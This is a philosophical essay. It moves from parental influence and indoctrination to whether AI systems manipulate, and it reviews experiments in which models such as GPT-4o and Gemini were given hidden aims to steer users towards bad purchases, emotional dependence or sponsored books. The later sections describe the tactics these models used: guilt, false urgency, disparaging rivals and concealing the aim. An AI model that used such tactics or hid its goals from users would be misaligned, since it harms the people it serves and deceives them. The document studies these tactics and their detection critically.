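Hohl's view still seems better than the exclusion view. It forbids most of what makes a dogmatic upbringing objectionable, and it doesn't require a father to hide from himself why he is telling his daughter about God. It also gives the child something she can check, since at fifteen she may well remember whether her father got angry when she disagreed, even though she can't know exactly what he intended ten years earlier.

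### The right to an open future

Another view is that parents may teach a child whatever they like as long as they leave her enough choices. In 1980 Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A six-year-old can't yet exercise an adult's right to choose her religion or career, but adults can violate that right in advance by leaving her no choice when she grows up. A common example in discussions of this idea is the Amish. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

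In *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, Ebels-Duggan interprets an open future as one in which various ways of life seem to the child like real possibilities, and then asks which ones should. Good parents raise a child to find it unthinkable to hurt people for no serious reason, which closes off a life of complete selfishness. So parents must decide which possibilities to keep open, and they can do this only by relying on their own convictions. Amish parents don't believe they are depriving their children of anything worth having. Ebels-Duggan concludes that critics of the Amish are really objecting to what the Amish teach, and that a government would be imposing its own outlook if it intervened.

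She is right that an open future isn't a neutral alternative to teaching values. But parents can be more or less one-sided in relying on their convictions. A Baptist mother can be certain that her faith is true and still notice that thoughtful people reject it, but she won't find many who defend hurting others for fun. Some of what keeps a child's future open, such as reading well, is also useful in almost any kind of life.

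Joseph Millum argued in 2014 that a child's right to an open future is useful only if we have a way to work out what it contains, and that Feinberg's argument from the rights of adults doesn't provide one. An adult's right to choose her religion mainly stops other people from interfering. It doesn't entitle her to find Buddhism appealing, so it is hard to see how her parents could have violated it by never mentioning Buddhism. Parents also can't keep every option open. A girl who practises gymnastics three hours a day isn't learning the violin in that time, and if she does a little of both she probably won't excel at either.

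Millum's criticism is hard to answer if the right to an open future is a right to as many options as possible. A child may still have a more modest right to get a decent education, learn that other people live differently, and be able to leave her parents' way of life without a ruinous penalty. But we have to justify that right by her interests in knowledge and in being able to change her mind, and once we have done so, the idea of an open future adds little.

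### When does teaching become indoctrination?

People who object to a religious or political upbringing often call it indoctrination, meaning roughly that it leaves beliefs or values closed to reasons and evidence. Philosophers disagree about what makes teaching count as indoctrination. Suppose a history teacher tells her class that their country has never fought an unjust war.

I. A. Snook argued in 1972 that a teacher indoctrinates pupils if she intends them to believe something regardless of the evidence. This definition applies to a propagandist but not to a teacher who is merely dull. It also doesn't apply to a teacher who lives in a country where every book praises its wars and who sincerely thinks the evidence supports that praise. She wants her pupils to follow the evidence, but they may still leave school unable to take criticism of their country seriously.

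Other philosophers identify indoctrination by its method. A teacher might make her class chant the claim, mock anyone who asks about a massacre, and keep certain books out of the library. Mockery and censorship are bad signs. Chanting is less clear, because children also learn their multiplication tables that way. If every non-rational method counted, teaching a toddler not to bite would be indoctrination. We could count only methods that make people worse at thinking about the subject later, but we would then be judging methods by their results.

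Antony Flew emphasised the content of indoctrination, which he thought concerned doctrines that are false or not known to be true. This explains why people accuse churches and political parties of it more often than chemistry departments. But a teacher can also get pupils to accept a true, well-established theory, such as evolution, so dogmatically that they cannot say what would count against it.

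The result of indoctrination seems to explain best why it is bad, since the pupil has to live with a closed mind. But results depend partly on luck. One pupil may become a fanatic despite patient and fair teaching, while another may be unaffected by years of propaganda. It makes sense to identify the harm by the result, and to decide how much to blame the teacher by looking at her aims and methods.

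With young children, it also takes time to see whether teaching has indoctrinated them. A four-year-old who thinks lying is wrong because her mother says so can't give any other reason, and she may not listen to one. That isn't indoctrination if at ten she can ask whether it was wrong to lie about liking a present. Likewise, the researchers who told ten-year-olds that they were tidy didn't indoctrinate them if the children could later decide that they weren't.

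### A vegetarian family

Marta is a vegetarian because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. She doesn't cook meat at home, tells her five-year-old son Jonas that animals can suffer, and reads him a story about a pig who escapes from a slaughterhouse. She would like him to agree with her. Her father keeps chickens, eats them, and argues with her about it in front of Jonas.

A ban on all formative influence wouldn't help Marta, since serving Jonas sausages would influence him too. On Noggle's view, if Jonas comes to find eating pigs horrible, the horror is authentically his. But that would also be true if Marta had shown him films of slaughterhouses until he had nightmares, so we need another explanation of why she shouldn't do that. Haji and Cuypers would probably allow the story and the meals, which don't stop him from becoming responsible for what he eats. They might object to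 the films if these left him with a revulsion he couldn't control. Ebels-Duggan's test identifies the same danger. At sixteen, Jonas may decide after some thought that his grandfather was right. If he can then eat a chicken sandwich, or leave it because he isn't hungry, his commitment to avoiding meat was under his authority. If he wants to eat it but gags, his upbringing has left him with a reaction that persists even though he has changed his mind.

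Habermas would approve of Marta's giving a reason. Jonas can ask whether his grandfather's chickens suffer, and she will have to think about it.

Clayton would object if Marta cooked lentils to make Jonas a vegetarian, but not if she cooked them because they were cheap and healthy. Swift would let her tell Jonas why she doesn't eat meat, so that he knows her better, and let her hope that he comes to agree. But Marta has a reply to both that a religious parent may lack. Swift thinks that parents should deliberately teach children how to treat others, as distinct from how to live their own lives. Marta thinks that killing a pig is a way of treating another badly, and that she is no more imposing a lifestyle on Jonas than if she taught him not to kick dogs. Whether she may aim at his agreement therefore depends on whether animals count among those others, which is what vegetarians and meat-eaters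 disagree about.

Hohl avoids some of this difficulty, because she would let Marta try to convince the child either way. Marta must not tell him that meat will make him ill if she doesn't believe it, punish him for eating his grandfather's chicken or make him tell visitors that he is a vegetarian. She doesn't have to cook chicken herself. Hohl requires outside influence of the kind the grandfather's arguments provide, so Marta shouldn't stop inviting the grandfather when he starts to persuade the child.

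She does little to threaten Jonas's future, since he can start eating meat as an adult whenever he likes. She isn't indoctrinating him by Snook's standard, because she wants him to think about the suffering of animals. Her methods seem fair if the story about the pig isn't the only one he hears. On Flew's account, she might be indoctrinating him if vegetarianism is a doctrine that nobody knows to be true, but his grandfather might be doing the same. The result will depend on whether Jonas can still consider his grandfather's views at sixteen.

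A father who teaches his daughter a religion could pass most of these tests by behaving as Marta does. The verdict changes if he tells her at five that people who stop believing go to hell. He may be sincere, in which case he doesn't break Hohl's rule against lying, and he isn't threatening to punish her himself. But he has taught her to expect a terrible punishment for the doubts she would need to judge whether he is right, whereas Marta doesn't make Jonas afraid to change his mind. Swift notices that a religious parent like this father may be unable to love his daughter in the way she needs without pressing her to believe, and says that every option involves some moral loss. The father could at least wait to mention hell until she is old enough to ask how he knows.

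## Can an AI system manipulate people without intending to?

Suppose a company wants people to open its language-learning app more often. Its software writes several hundred reminders, sends each to a few thousand users and keeps the one that brings the most people back. A month later, everyone who misses two days gets the message "I thought you were serious this time." If a friend wrote that, we would call it a guilt trip. But nobody at the company wrote or picked the message, and nobody wanted users to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem with a similar algorithm, which tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase a target behaviour.

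Several definitions of manipulation exclude this case because they require intention. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt to lead someone astray, Renzo's requires intentional interference with a person's response to reasons, and Susser and colleagues require intentional hiding. Philosophers disagree about whether software can have intentions. Either nobody has manipulated the app's users, or these definitions are too narrow.

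### People who don't mean to manipulate

The definitions may be too strict even when applied to people. In 2014 Marcia Baron argued that a manipulator needs only "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants" and recklessness about how he gets it. He need not be aware of this aim. A father who wants his grown-up son to phone more often may say whatever comes into his head until the son gives in, without deciding to use guilt or caring whether he does.

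Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose lavish presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty. She doesn't consciously intend this effect. Manne thinks people can manipulate others even while consciously trying not to, like Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who can't seem to stop himself. But she still thinks Joan must have some motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to count as manipulating her relatives. Without one, they might feel manipulated when they hadn't been. The encyclopedia adds that young children often seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

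So conscious intention is probably too strict a requirement, but Baron and Manne both still require some aim or motive. The company has an aim, since it wants people to open the app, and it let software find the means without checking what they were. By Baron's standard, the company looks reckless. It is less clear that the software could be reckless, because recklessness is a failure to care by someone who was able to care.

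### Machines without minds

One answer is that only people manipulate. Sven Nyholm, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), compares this view to the slogan that guns don't kill people. He thinks a self-driving car is a kind of agent, because it finds its own way to a destination. But nobody can hold the car morally responsible, and manipulativeness is a vice we hold people responsible for. The drawback is that if the company's staff had no manipulative intention either, nobody manipulated the users, even though the users felt the same guilt as if a marketing manager had written the message.

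The opposite answer is that manipulation requires no state of mind. Allen Wood holds that advertising as an institution manipulates people by encouraging them to think only about their immediate interests, although an institution has no mind. In another chapter of the book, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors test this kind of view with the example of Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, feels anxious and steps around it. The mud has caused a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it would be absurd to say that it manipulated her.

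Pepp and her co-authors therefore add the condition that a thing's behaviour or features manipulate people only if they occur partly because they tend to influence people in that way. The mud fails this condition, since it would look the same whatever effect it had on Jane. The reminder is on users' screens because it brings them back by making them feel guilty, so it meets the condition. So do Joan's presents, which she gives partly because they tend to make her relatives feel guilty.

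This condition excludes accidents without requiring a mind, but it also lets in some odd cases. Some orchids look like female wasps because that shape attracts male wasps, which then spread the pollen. Perhaps we can say that the orchid manipulates the wasp. It is harder to say that a newborn manipulates her parents, although babies probably cry as they do because the sound is hard to ignore. Pepp and her co-authors can reply that their condition is necessary, not sufficient, and that a crying baby doesn't usually make her parents think or feel anything inappropriate.

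One compromise is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, much as a crime scene can "suggest" that a burglar came in through the window. Nyholm thinks technologies can influence people in "manipulation-like" ways, and can also belong to human-machine teams that manipulate people. In the case of the app, the software found the guilt trip, while the company supplied the goal and took the money. That seems a fair description, but it doesn't explain why the team's conduct was manipulation if none of its human members meant to make anyone feel guilty, unless we add something like Baron's recklessness.

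Pepp and her co-authors tentatively prefer to ask what we need the concept of manipulation for. A regulator could not prove that an algorithm had an intention, but could show that a message works through guilt and that the software keeps using it because it works. This is a good reason for a regulator to adopt a definition that doesn't require intention. It is a weaker reason for a user who wants to know whether someone has wronged her, as a friend would have by sending the same words.

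AI researchers have proposed definitions with similar practical aims. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. A chatbot that planned how to win back a particular user would probably qualify, while the app's software, which only counts how many people come back, might not.

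Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, don't require intent. They call an AI system's communication manipulative if the person's response benefits the system and comes about because the communication bypasses her reasoning, gives her a faulty state of mind, or puts her under pressure. They admit that this may cover a sad story, or a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They accept such a broad definition because they want to notice manipulation wherever it occurs and decide afterwards whether to act on it. That makes sense for a safety check, but it would be unfair to use the definition to accuse anyone.

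### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's definition of manipulation also fits machines. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he argues that a manipulator picks a means of influence because it works, not to show people their reasons. The manipulator's goal can simply be a system's function, such as keeping people watching a video site. Klenk compares the manipulator to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. He also discusses website owners who let testing software install whichever design sells most. They may want only more sales but end up with a page that tricks customers.

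The guilt-tripping reminder fits this definition well. But suppose the winning message had been "Today's lesson takes four minutes." That message is true and gives a busy person a reason to open the app. The software would still have chosen it only because it worked, so on Klenk's definition the message would be manipulative too. Klenk sees a similar danger that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would erase the difference between its legitimate and illegitimate uses.

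He suggests testing for indifference by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The message about four minutes might be the same in both cases, but the guilt trip would not. This test gives better verdicts, though it also clears a company that doesn't care about its users' reasons but happens to give them a good one. Perhaps that is right, because users would have no complaint about that message, though they would still have grounds to distrust the company's next one.

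### Careless designers

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes another approach, arguing that an AI system can have an intention to manipulate based on its designer's intention, which an app's stated purpose may reveal. The paper discusses a chatbot whose publicity promised "an actual emotional connection" with an AI that "almost seems human". Such publicity is strong evidence that the chatbot's makers intended users to grow attached to it.

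This doesn't help with the language app, whose makers never intended to make users feel guilty. The encyclopedia also mentions a looser version, in which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from interacting with users in manipulative ways. By this standard, a company that lets its software send any message that works has not taken enough care.

It can be hard to say who was careless. Klenk (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that responsibility may become unclear among developers, deploying companies and users. One firm may have trained the language model, another may have told it to increase use, and an employee may have switched on the automatic testing. The company's position also changes if users complain about the guilt trip and it leaves the message running, because it has then chosen the message.

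Suppose instead that the company filtered the reminders, had staff read samples and still missed one guilt trip. If manipulation requires careless design, nobody manipulated the users who received it. That test seems right for deciding whom to blame but is wrong for deciding which messages to take down, so some laws take into account a system's effects as well as its purpose.

### Choices people would endorse

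In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines manipulation without reference to the state of mind of the system or its designer. On his definition, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to make a person swap the option she would otherwise have chosen for one that, under "semi-ideal conditions", she would regard as worse.

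A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available information relevant to her choice and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions from the information. He wants conditions we could actually put people in, at least roughly, so that we can find out what they would choose instead of deciding for them what is rational or good.

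She must also endorse the choice for her actual situation. A woman who knew her lump was harmless would not need a scan, but she could still advise her uninformed self to have one.

Suppose Nadia pays £10 a month for the language app and is about to cancel, but the reminder makes her feel guilty and she keeps paying. To apply Tarsney's test, we would show her the prices of rival courses and the research on learning from apps, then give her a weekend to think. The reminder is manipulative if she would then say that cancelling was better for her, and if it tends to have this effect on people like her. It wouldn't count as manipulative if she would rather keep the app because she is moving to Madrid in the spring.

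Tarsney defines deception similarly. Suppose Nadia thinks she has a 30% chance of speaking decent Spanish within a year, but would say 50% under semi-ideal conditions. A message that lowers her estimate to 20% or raises it to 90% is deceptive, because either change leaves her further from 50% than she started.

Relying on people's own informed judgement also rules out a kind of paternalism. If the standard were what people really ought to believe or do, an AI system might be allowed to hide a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly believe it was safe. Tarsney thinks we should not permit such paternalism for the foreseeable future, because it would promote the beliefs and values of whoever developed or regulated the system.

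His test is easier to apply to software than one based on intention. It also avoids a difficulty he finds in the account by Carroll and colleagues, that a system's behaviour might fit no coherent set of aims and still push people steadily in one direction.

### Stricter standards for machines than for people

Much ordinary human speech is misleading by this test. For example, a lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will acquit her client, or a car manufacturer mentions its safety award but not that a competitor won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks we can tolerate this from people because we expect it and can allow for it, and because people's abilities are similar enough to limit how far one person can exploit another.

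AI systems undermine both conditions. They can write a different message for each of millions of people, and may become persuasive enough to do serious harm without saying anything false. People may also trust them blindly. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so completely that an app could easily send him past particular billboards. He also cites work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who suggest that AI systems could meet higher standards than people can, that it is easier to check whether they do, and that a machine's freedom to lie may matter less than a person's.

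This is persuasive for advertising and politics, but less so for encouragement. Tarsney's list of tolerated insincerity includes a teacher who tells a pupil she is confident he can master the material when she doesn't really believe it. An AI tutor that said the same to millions of struggling pupils would be deceptive by his test if it left them more hopeful than the evidence justified, though some of them would probably learn more as a result.

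Testing every system directly would take too long. Evaluators would have to compare what people choose before reading its messages, after reading them, and under semi-ideal conditions, which would take thousands of hours of work for a single model. Tarsney proposes "defensive systems" instead, meaning other AI systems that detect misleading statements and add the information a reader needs. He would help them with three rules of "extreme transparency", which require AI-generated content to carry:

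- the exact version of the model that produced it
- the prompt
- the full output before anyone edited it

These rules would catch a campaign that told a model to frighten pensioners. They would do less about the language app, where the prompt might be only "Write a friendly reminder" and nobody edited the output. The company arrived at the guilt trip by testing hundreds of messages and keeping the one that worked best, so users would also need to know how the message was selected.

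### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Klenk's 2025 chapter points out that persuasion with a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means. This suggests an objection to any test based on what people end up believing or doing. One of his earlier examples is a digital health assistant that tells someone, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If she would endorse eating better, the remark isn't manipulative by Tarsney's test, however crudely it plays on her shame. Likewise, the nurse who flirts with a patient until he takes his heart medicine isn't manipulating him by that test.

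Tarsney would probably accept this, because he thinks what matters is whether an AI system leads people to choices they would endorse on informed reflection. He is proposing a standard for AI, not analysing what the word ordinarily means. But people who object to the health assistant have a coherent complaint about how it treated someone, which a test of results leaves out.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes a different complaint, that Tarsney's definition of deception groups simple and fairly harmless cases with the strategic deception that could cause large-scale harm. He wants to bring back something like beliefs and desires, defined only by how they guide behaviour, so that even a thermostat has very simple ones. On his account, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something it represents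 as false, and does so because it has a state that works like a desire for her to believe it.

A similar complaint applies to manipulation. Suppose a chatbot detects that a user grows sad when she talks about her late father, and mentions him whenever she tries to log off. By Tarsney's test, this may be no more manipulative than the language app's reminder. But a system that can identify people's weaknesses could find another tactic if its makers blocked this one. Tarsney accepts that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of situations. Berger's approach is therefore better for finding dangerous systems, but it would not help Nadia, who needs protection from the reminder whether or not the software has anything like a desire.

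### When the conversation forms the values

Tarsney's test also works only for someone with a settled standpoint from which to endorse a choice. Neither Tarsney nor Berger asks what happens when the conversation itself forms that standpoint.

Lena is thirteen and talks to a chatbot every evening. It often tells her that people who need a lot of friends are shallow, because its software repeats the kinds of remarks after which she stays longer. A year later she leaves the choir where most of her friends are. She is content and says leaving wasn't a mistake, though at thirteen she would have said it was. More information and more time might not settle who is right, because the younger and older Lena disagree about what is worth having.

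If we judge the chatbot's influence by the values she had at thirteen, we would also have to condemn good teachers who changed what she cared about. The influence passes if we use her values at fourteen, but only because it was so effective in changing them. The conditions hardly make sense for a five-year-old, who might need ten years before she could think properly about whether honesty matters. By then, other people would have formed the values she used to answer.

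The best fix is probably to tell Lena where her values came from. Companies don't usually publish their test results, so Tarsney's conditions would leave them out unless the law required disclosure. If Lena learned that the software had retained those remarks because they kept her online, she might well be furious. But if she shrugged and said the remarks were true anyway, she would be judging them by values they had helped give her, as Tonya would be if she forgave Irving.

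Klenk's definition depends on why the chatbot made its remark on a particular evening, not on what Lena would endorse. The chatbot made it because such remarks kept her talking. Her choir teacher may also hope to change what she cares about when he tells her that singing with other people is worth the effort, but he says it because he believes it and thinks she may come to see why. Very young children are a harder case, because a parent who tells a two-year-old not to bite can't yet explain the reasons to him and chooses words partly because they work. But she isn't indifferent to reasons if she means to explain them as soon as he can understand.

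## What do experiments show about AI systems that set out to influence people?

It is hard to say what the language app's software was trying to do to its users. Experimenters avoid some of this difficulty by choosing the AI system's aim themselves. For example, they might tell it to promote a particular book and then see how it affects people who don't know about the instruction.

An AI system can change people's minds in such an experiment without manipulating them. Suppose a chatbot talks to a hundred savers and forty of them move their money into a riskier fund. It may have explained something they had overlooked, or it may have exaggerated the danger of inflation until they panicked. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what methods the chatbot used, whether the savers realised what it was trying to do, and whether they made a worse choice. They also need a comparison group,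 because some savers would have moved their money anyway.

Which measurement matters most depends on how manipulation is defined. If it is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues hold, researchers have to find out what the savers noticed. If it is interference with a person's response to reasons, as Renzo holds, they have to examine what the chatbot said. Under Tarsney's test, they have to find out whether the savers would still endorse the choice after seeing the relevant information and thinking it over. Few experiments measure all three of these things.

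### Do manipulative tactics work better?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured tactics and results separately. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, while another gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A third group of participants read cards that also favoured one side instead of talking to the model, so the studies compared the model with one-sided reading rather than with no influence.

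In the policy studies, the researchers had another AI model check the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version. But the two versions had similar results. Among people who began on the opposite side, about 49% changed sides after talking to the model told to manipulate, 46% after talking to the other version and 31% after reading the cards. The difference between the first two figures could be chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people signed a petition or gave up part of their payment for a cause.

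People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, as Irving did with Tonya. The counts of each tactic are also rough, because the AI model that made them agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples.

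The instruction to manipulate did make some difference outside politics. Among people who had no preference or already leaned towards the investment the model favoured, 49% became much firmer after talking to the version told to manipulate, against 42% with the other version and 17% with the cards. On supplements, 55% switched to the one the manipulative version favoured, against 41% with the other version, which did no better than the cards. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear that the tactics caused these differences.

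Participants also rated whether the chatbot's "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself". In the investment studies, both versions scored about 3.8 out of 5, although both had a secret goal. This measures awareness only indirectly, but it suggests that many people did not suspect such a goal. On the hidden-influence view, then, either version manipulated the people it persuaded without their realising its goal. A definition based on interference with reasons would count a reply that uses false urgency as manipulation, but not one that gives a fair argument. Akbulut and colleagues favour this second kind of definition, and they regard attempts at manipulation as harmful even when nobody changes their mind.

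### Advice with a hidden aim

People who don't suspect a chatbot's aim may follow its advice against their own interests. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this by giving 233 people imaginary decisions to make, some about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. The bad purchases included a cheap product that might not exist and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

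Participants rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with one of three chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again. One chatbot simply tried to help. The other two had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular bad option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

People moved to a bad option in about 60% of purchase decisions with either manipulative chatbot. With the helpful chatbot, they did so in either 28% or 36%; the paper's results section and abstract disagree. In emotional decisions, people moved to a bad option about 42% of the time with the manipulative chatbots and 13% of the time with the helpful one.

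The list of tactics made almost no difference to these figures. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people's decisions. That is a little too strong, because even the chatbot without the list had information about each person's personality traits and instructions to consider the related weaknesses. It may already have learned in training how to use those weaknesses.

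Some people said, without being asked, that they suspected the chatbot of having a motive of its own. In the purchase decisions, 29% of those whose chatbot had the list mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot didn't. So the list may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. Most people still called both chatbots helpful.

The shopping cases count as manipulation on either definition, because the chatbot hid its aim and steered people to products that didn't meet the needs described to them. The emotional cases are less clear, because the researchers used psychological research on coping to decide which response was best. They classed venting after criticism at work as a bad option, but someone might reasonably prefer it to making a plan. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary person, so they had nothing to lose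 by following bad advice.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States chose a practical question to discuss with GPT-4o. The model had a harmful secret aim for some participants, such as making a lonely person depend on it, and a benign one for others, such as encouraging that person to seek support offline. For a third group, it had no secret aim. All participants rated a statement related to the topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

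When the model had a harmful secret aim, people's ratings moved about 10 points in the intended direction. Benign aims had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and ratings also changed little on average when the model had no secret aim. Giving the model personal information about the user made no significant difference.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the benign statements may have persuaded people less because many already agreed with them and had little room to move. Someone who already believes that friends matter can't become much more convinced of it. If so, the experiment doesn't show that a harmful aim makes a model more persuasive.

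The definitions differ over the benign aims. Suppose the model has the hidden aim of getting a lonely man to phone his sister, and gives him good reasons to do it. By Susser and colleagues' definition, this is a manipulative practice if the model hides what it is doing, and manipulation if it also succeeds. Renzo would not object, because the model helps the man respond to reasons he already has. Renzo's verdict seems better, because a friend who suggested the same call would rarely announce a strategy first.

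A chatbot can also distort the evidence people reason from. *The Illusion of Choice*, a 2026 study, used artificial decisions with known right answers and an AI system that looked up information before replying. The researchers planted corrupted sources and told the system to present what it found in a misleading way. This reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and the accuracy of AI agents deciding on people's behalf by up to 28 points. This would be manipulation under both definitions if the people didn't know about it. Few decisions outside an experiment have a known right answer, so it is usually much harder to measure how much someone has been harmed.

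### Selling a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

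The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could identify the promoted ones. Each person's identification score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average score.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
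| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot therefore had little effect by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. The chatbot was less influential when it hid the attempt, perhaps because it could no longer push as hard, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often with it as with the search engine.

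The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books enthusiastically. They seldom made outright false claims, but they often raised doubts about the other books or described them in a sentence or two that gave readers no reason to be interested. These two tactics correlated most strongly with success. Because the models chose their own tactics, the correlation doesn't establish that the tactics caused the success, and easily swayed readers may have led the models to use them more.

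The chatbot's doubt about a rival book, such as that a novel is slow to start, may be true, but the chatbot raised it because another book was sponsored. It would probably have kept quiet if the rival had been sponsored instead. This resembles Gorin's medical researcher, who told patients only the facts that favoured his drug. It also fits Klenk's idea of indifference to reasons, because sponsorship was random and unrelated to which book would suit the reader. So the unlabelled sales talk counts as manipulation whether we define manipulation by hiddenness or by interference with reasons.

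It is harder to tell whether the readers ended up with worse books. Salvi and colleagues let everyone keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and by about 1 point in the search group.

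Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. They may be right, but the readers were comparing their book with a dollar, not with the book they would have chosen without the sales talk. A reader might be content with a thriller and still have preferred the history of Venice that the chatbot called heavy going. To apply Tarsney's test, the researchers would have had to offer that reader both books again, with fair descriptions and time to think.

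### Labels and warnings

Salvi and colleagues tested the natural remedy, which is to tell people that someone has paid for the recommendation. They warned one group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and put the word "Sponsored" beside each of them. They expected this to weaken the chatbot's influence, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison is slightly uncertain because they recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the other.

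People who saw the labels were better at identifying the promoted books, but their average score was only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the advertising. In some conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign that a book was good.

A label that doesn't reduce sales can still be useful, because a reader may see it, allow for it and want the book anyway. But that explanation doesn't fit the low identification scores very well, since people who had properly taken in the labels should have been able to say which books the chatbot was promoting.

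Labels help even less when people overlook them. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers. One participant asked for help with a job application and got a cover letter that praised the design program Canva. The 179 participants used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a "Sponsored" button that opened an explanation. About half of the people shown the button said they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked it.

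Most people who saw the advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions, and some thought the links to advertisers were references. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings. These comparisons are tentative because each of the six groups had only about 30 people. They also measure opinions of the chatbot rather than effects on what people would buy.

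When the researchers explained the advertising, some participants said they felt angry or tricked. That suggests the influence had been hidden from them, but doesn't prove that it changed any of their decisions. Under the definitions based on interference, whether an advertisement counts as manipulation depends on its content and how the user understands it. A relevant link to a cooking site may give a user a reason to visit it, but if she thinks the link is there as evidence for the chatbot's advice, she has misunderstood what kind of reason the link gives her.

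People who notice a "Sponsored" button can tell roughly who is influencing them and why, but not how. Susser and colleagues want the method disclosed too. Readers in the book experiment were also warned that the chatbot would promote certain titles, but not that the doubts it raised about other titles were part of the promotion, so even with the label, something important may have stayed hidden. A clearer notice might have said, "The seller wants you to choose this book, and I may be harder on the others," but neither team tested one like that.

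Tang and colleagues propose putting disclosures and advertising controls into the conversation, because more people asked the chatbot to stop the advertisements than clicked the button. This seems sensible, since someone who has a question about a recommendation can ask it at once. It would work only if the chatbot answered honestly, and it would do little for people who never suspected anything.

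A label also can't make a distorted comparison fair. At best, it lets people correct for the distortion. That was hard for the readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment because their information about every book came from the same chatbot.

### Persuading people with facts

In political arguments, AI systems seem to change people's minds mainly by giving them information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models tried to move each person towards a particular position. Everyone rated their agreement with that position before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

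The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to offer plenty of facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to appeal to people's own moral values did worse than that. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained after a month.

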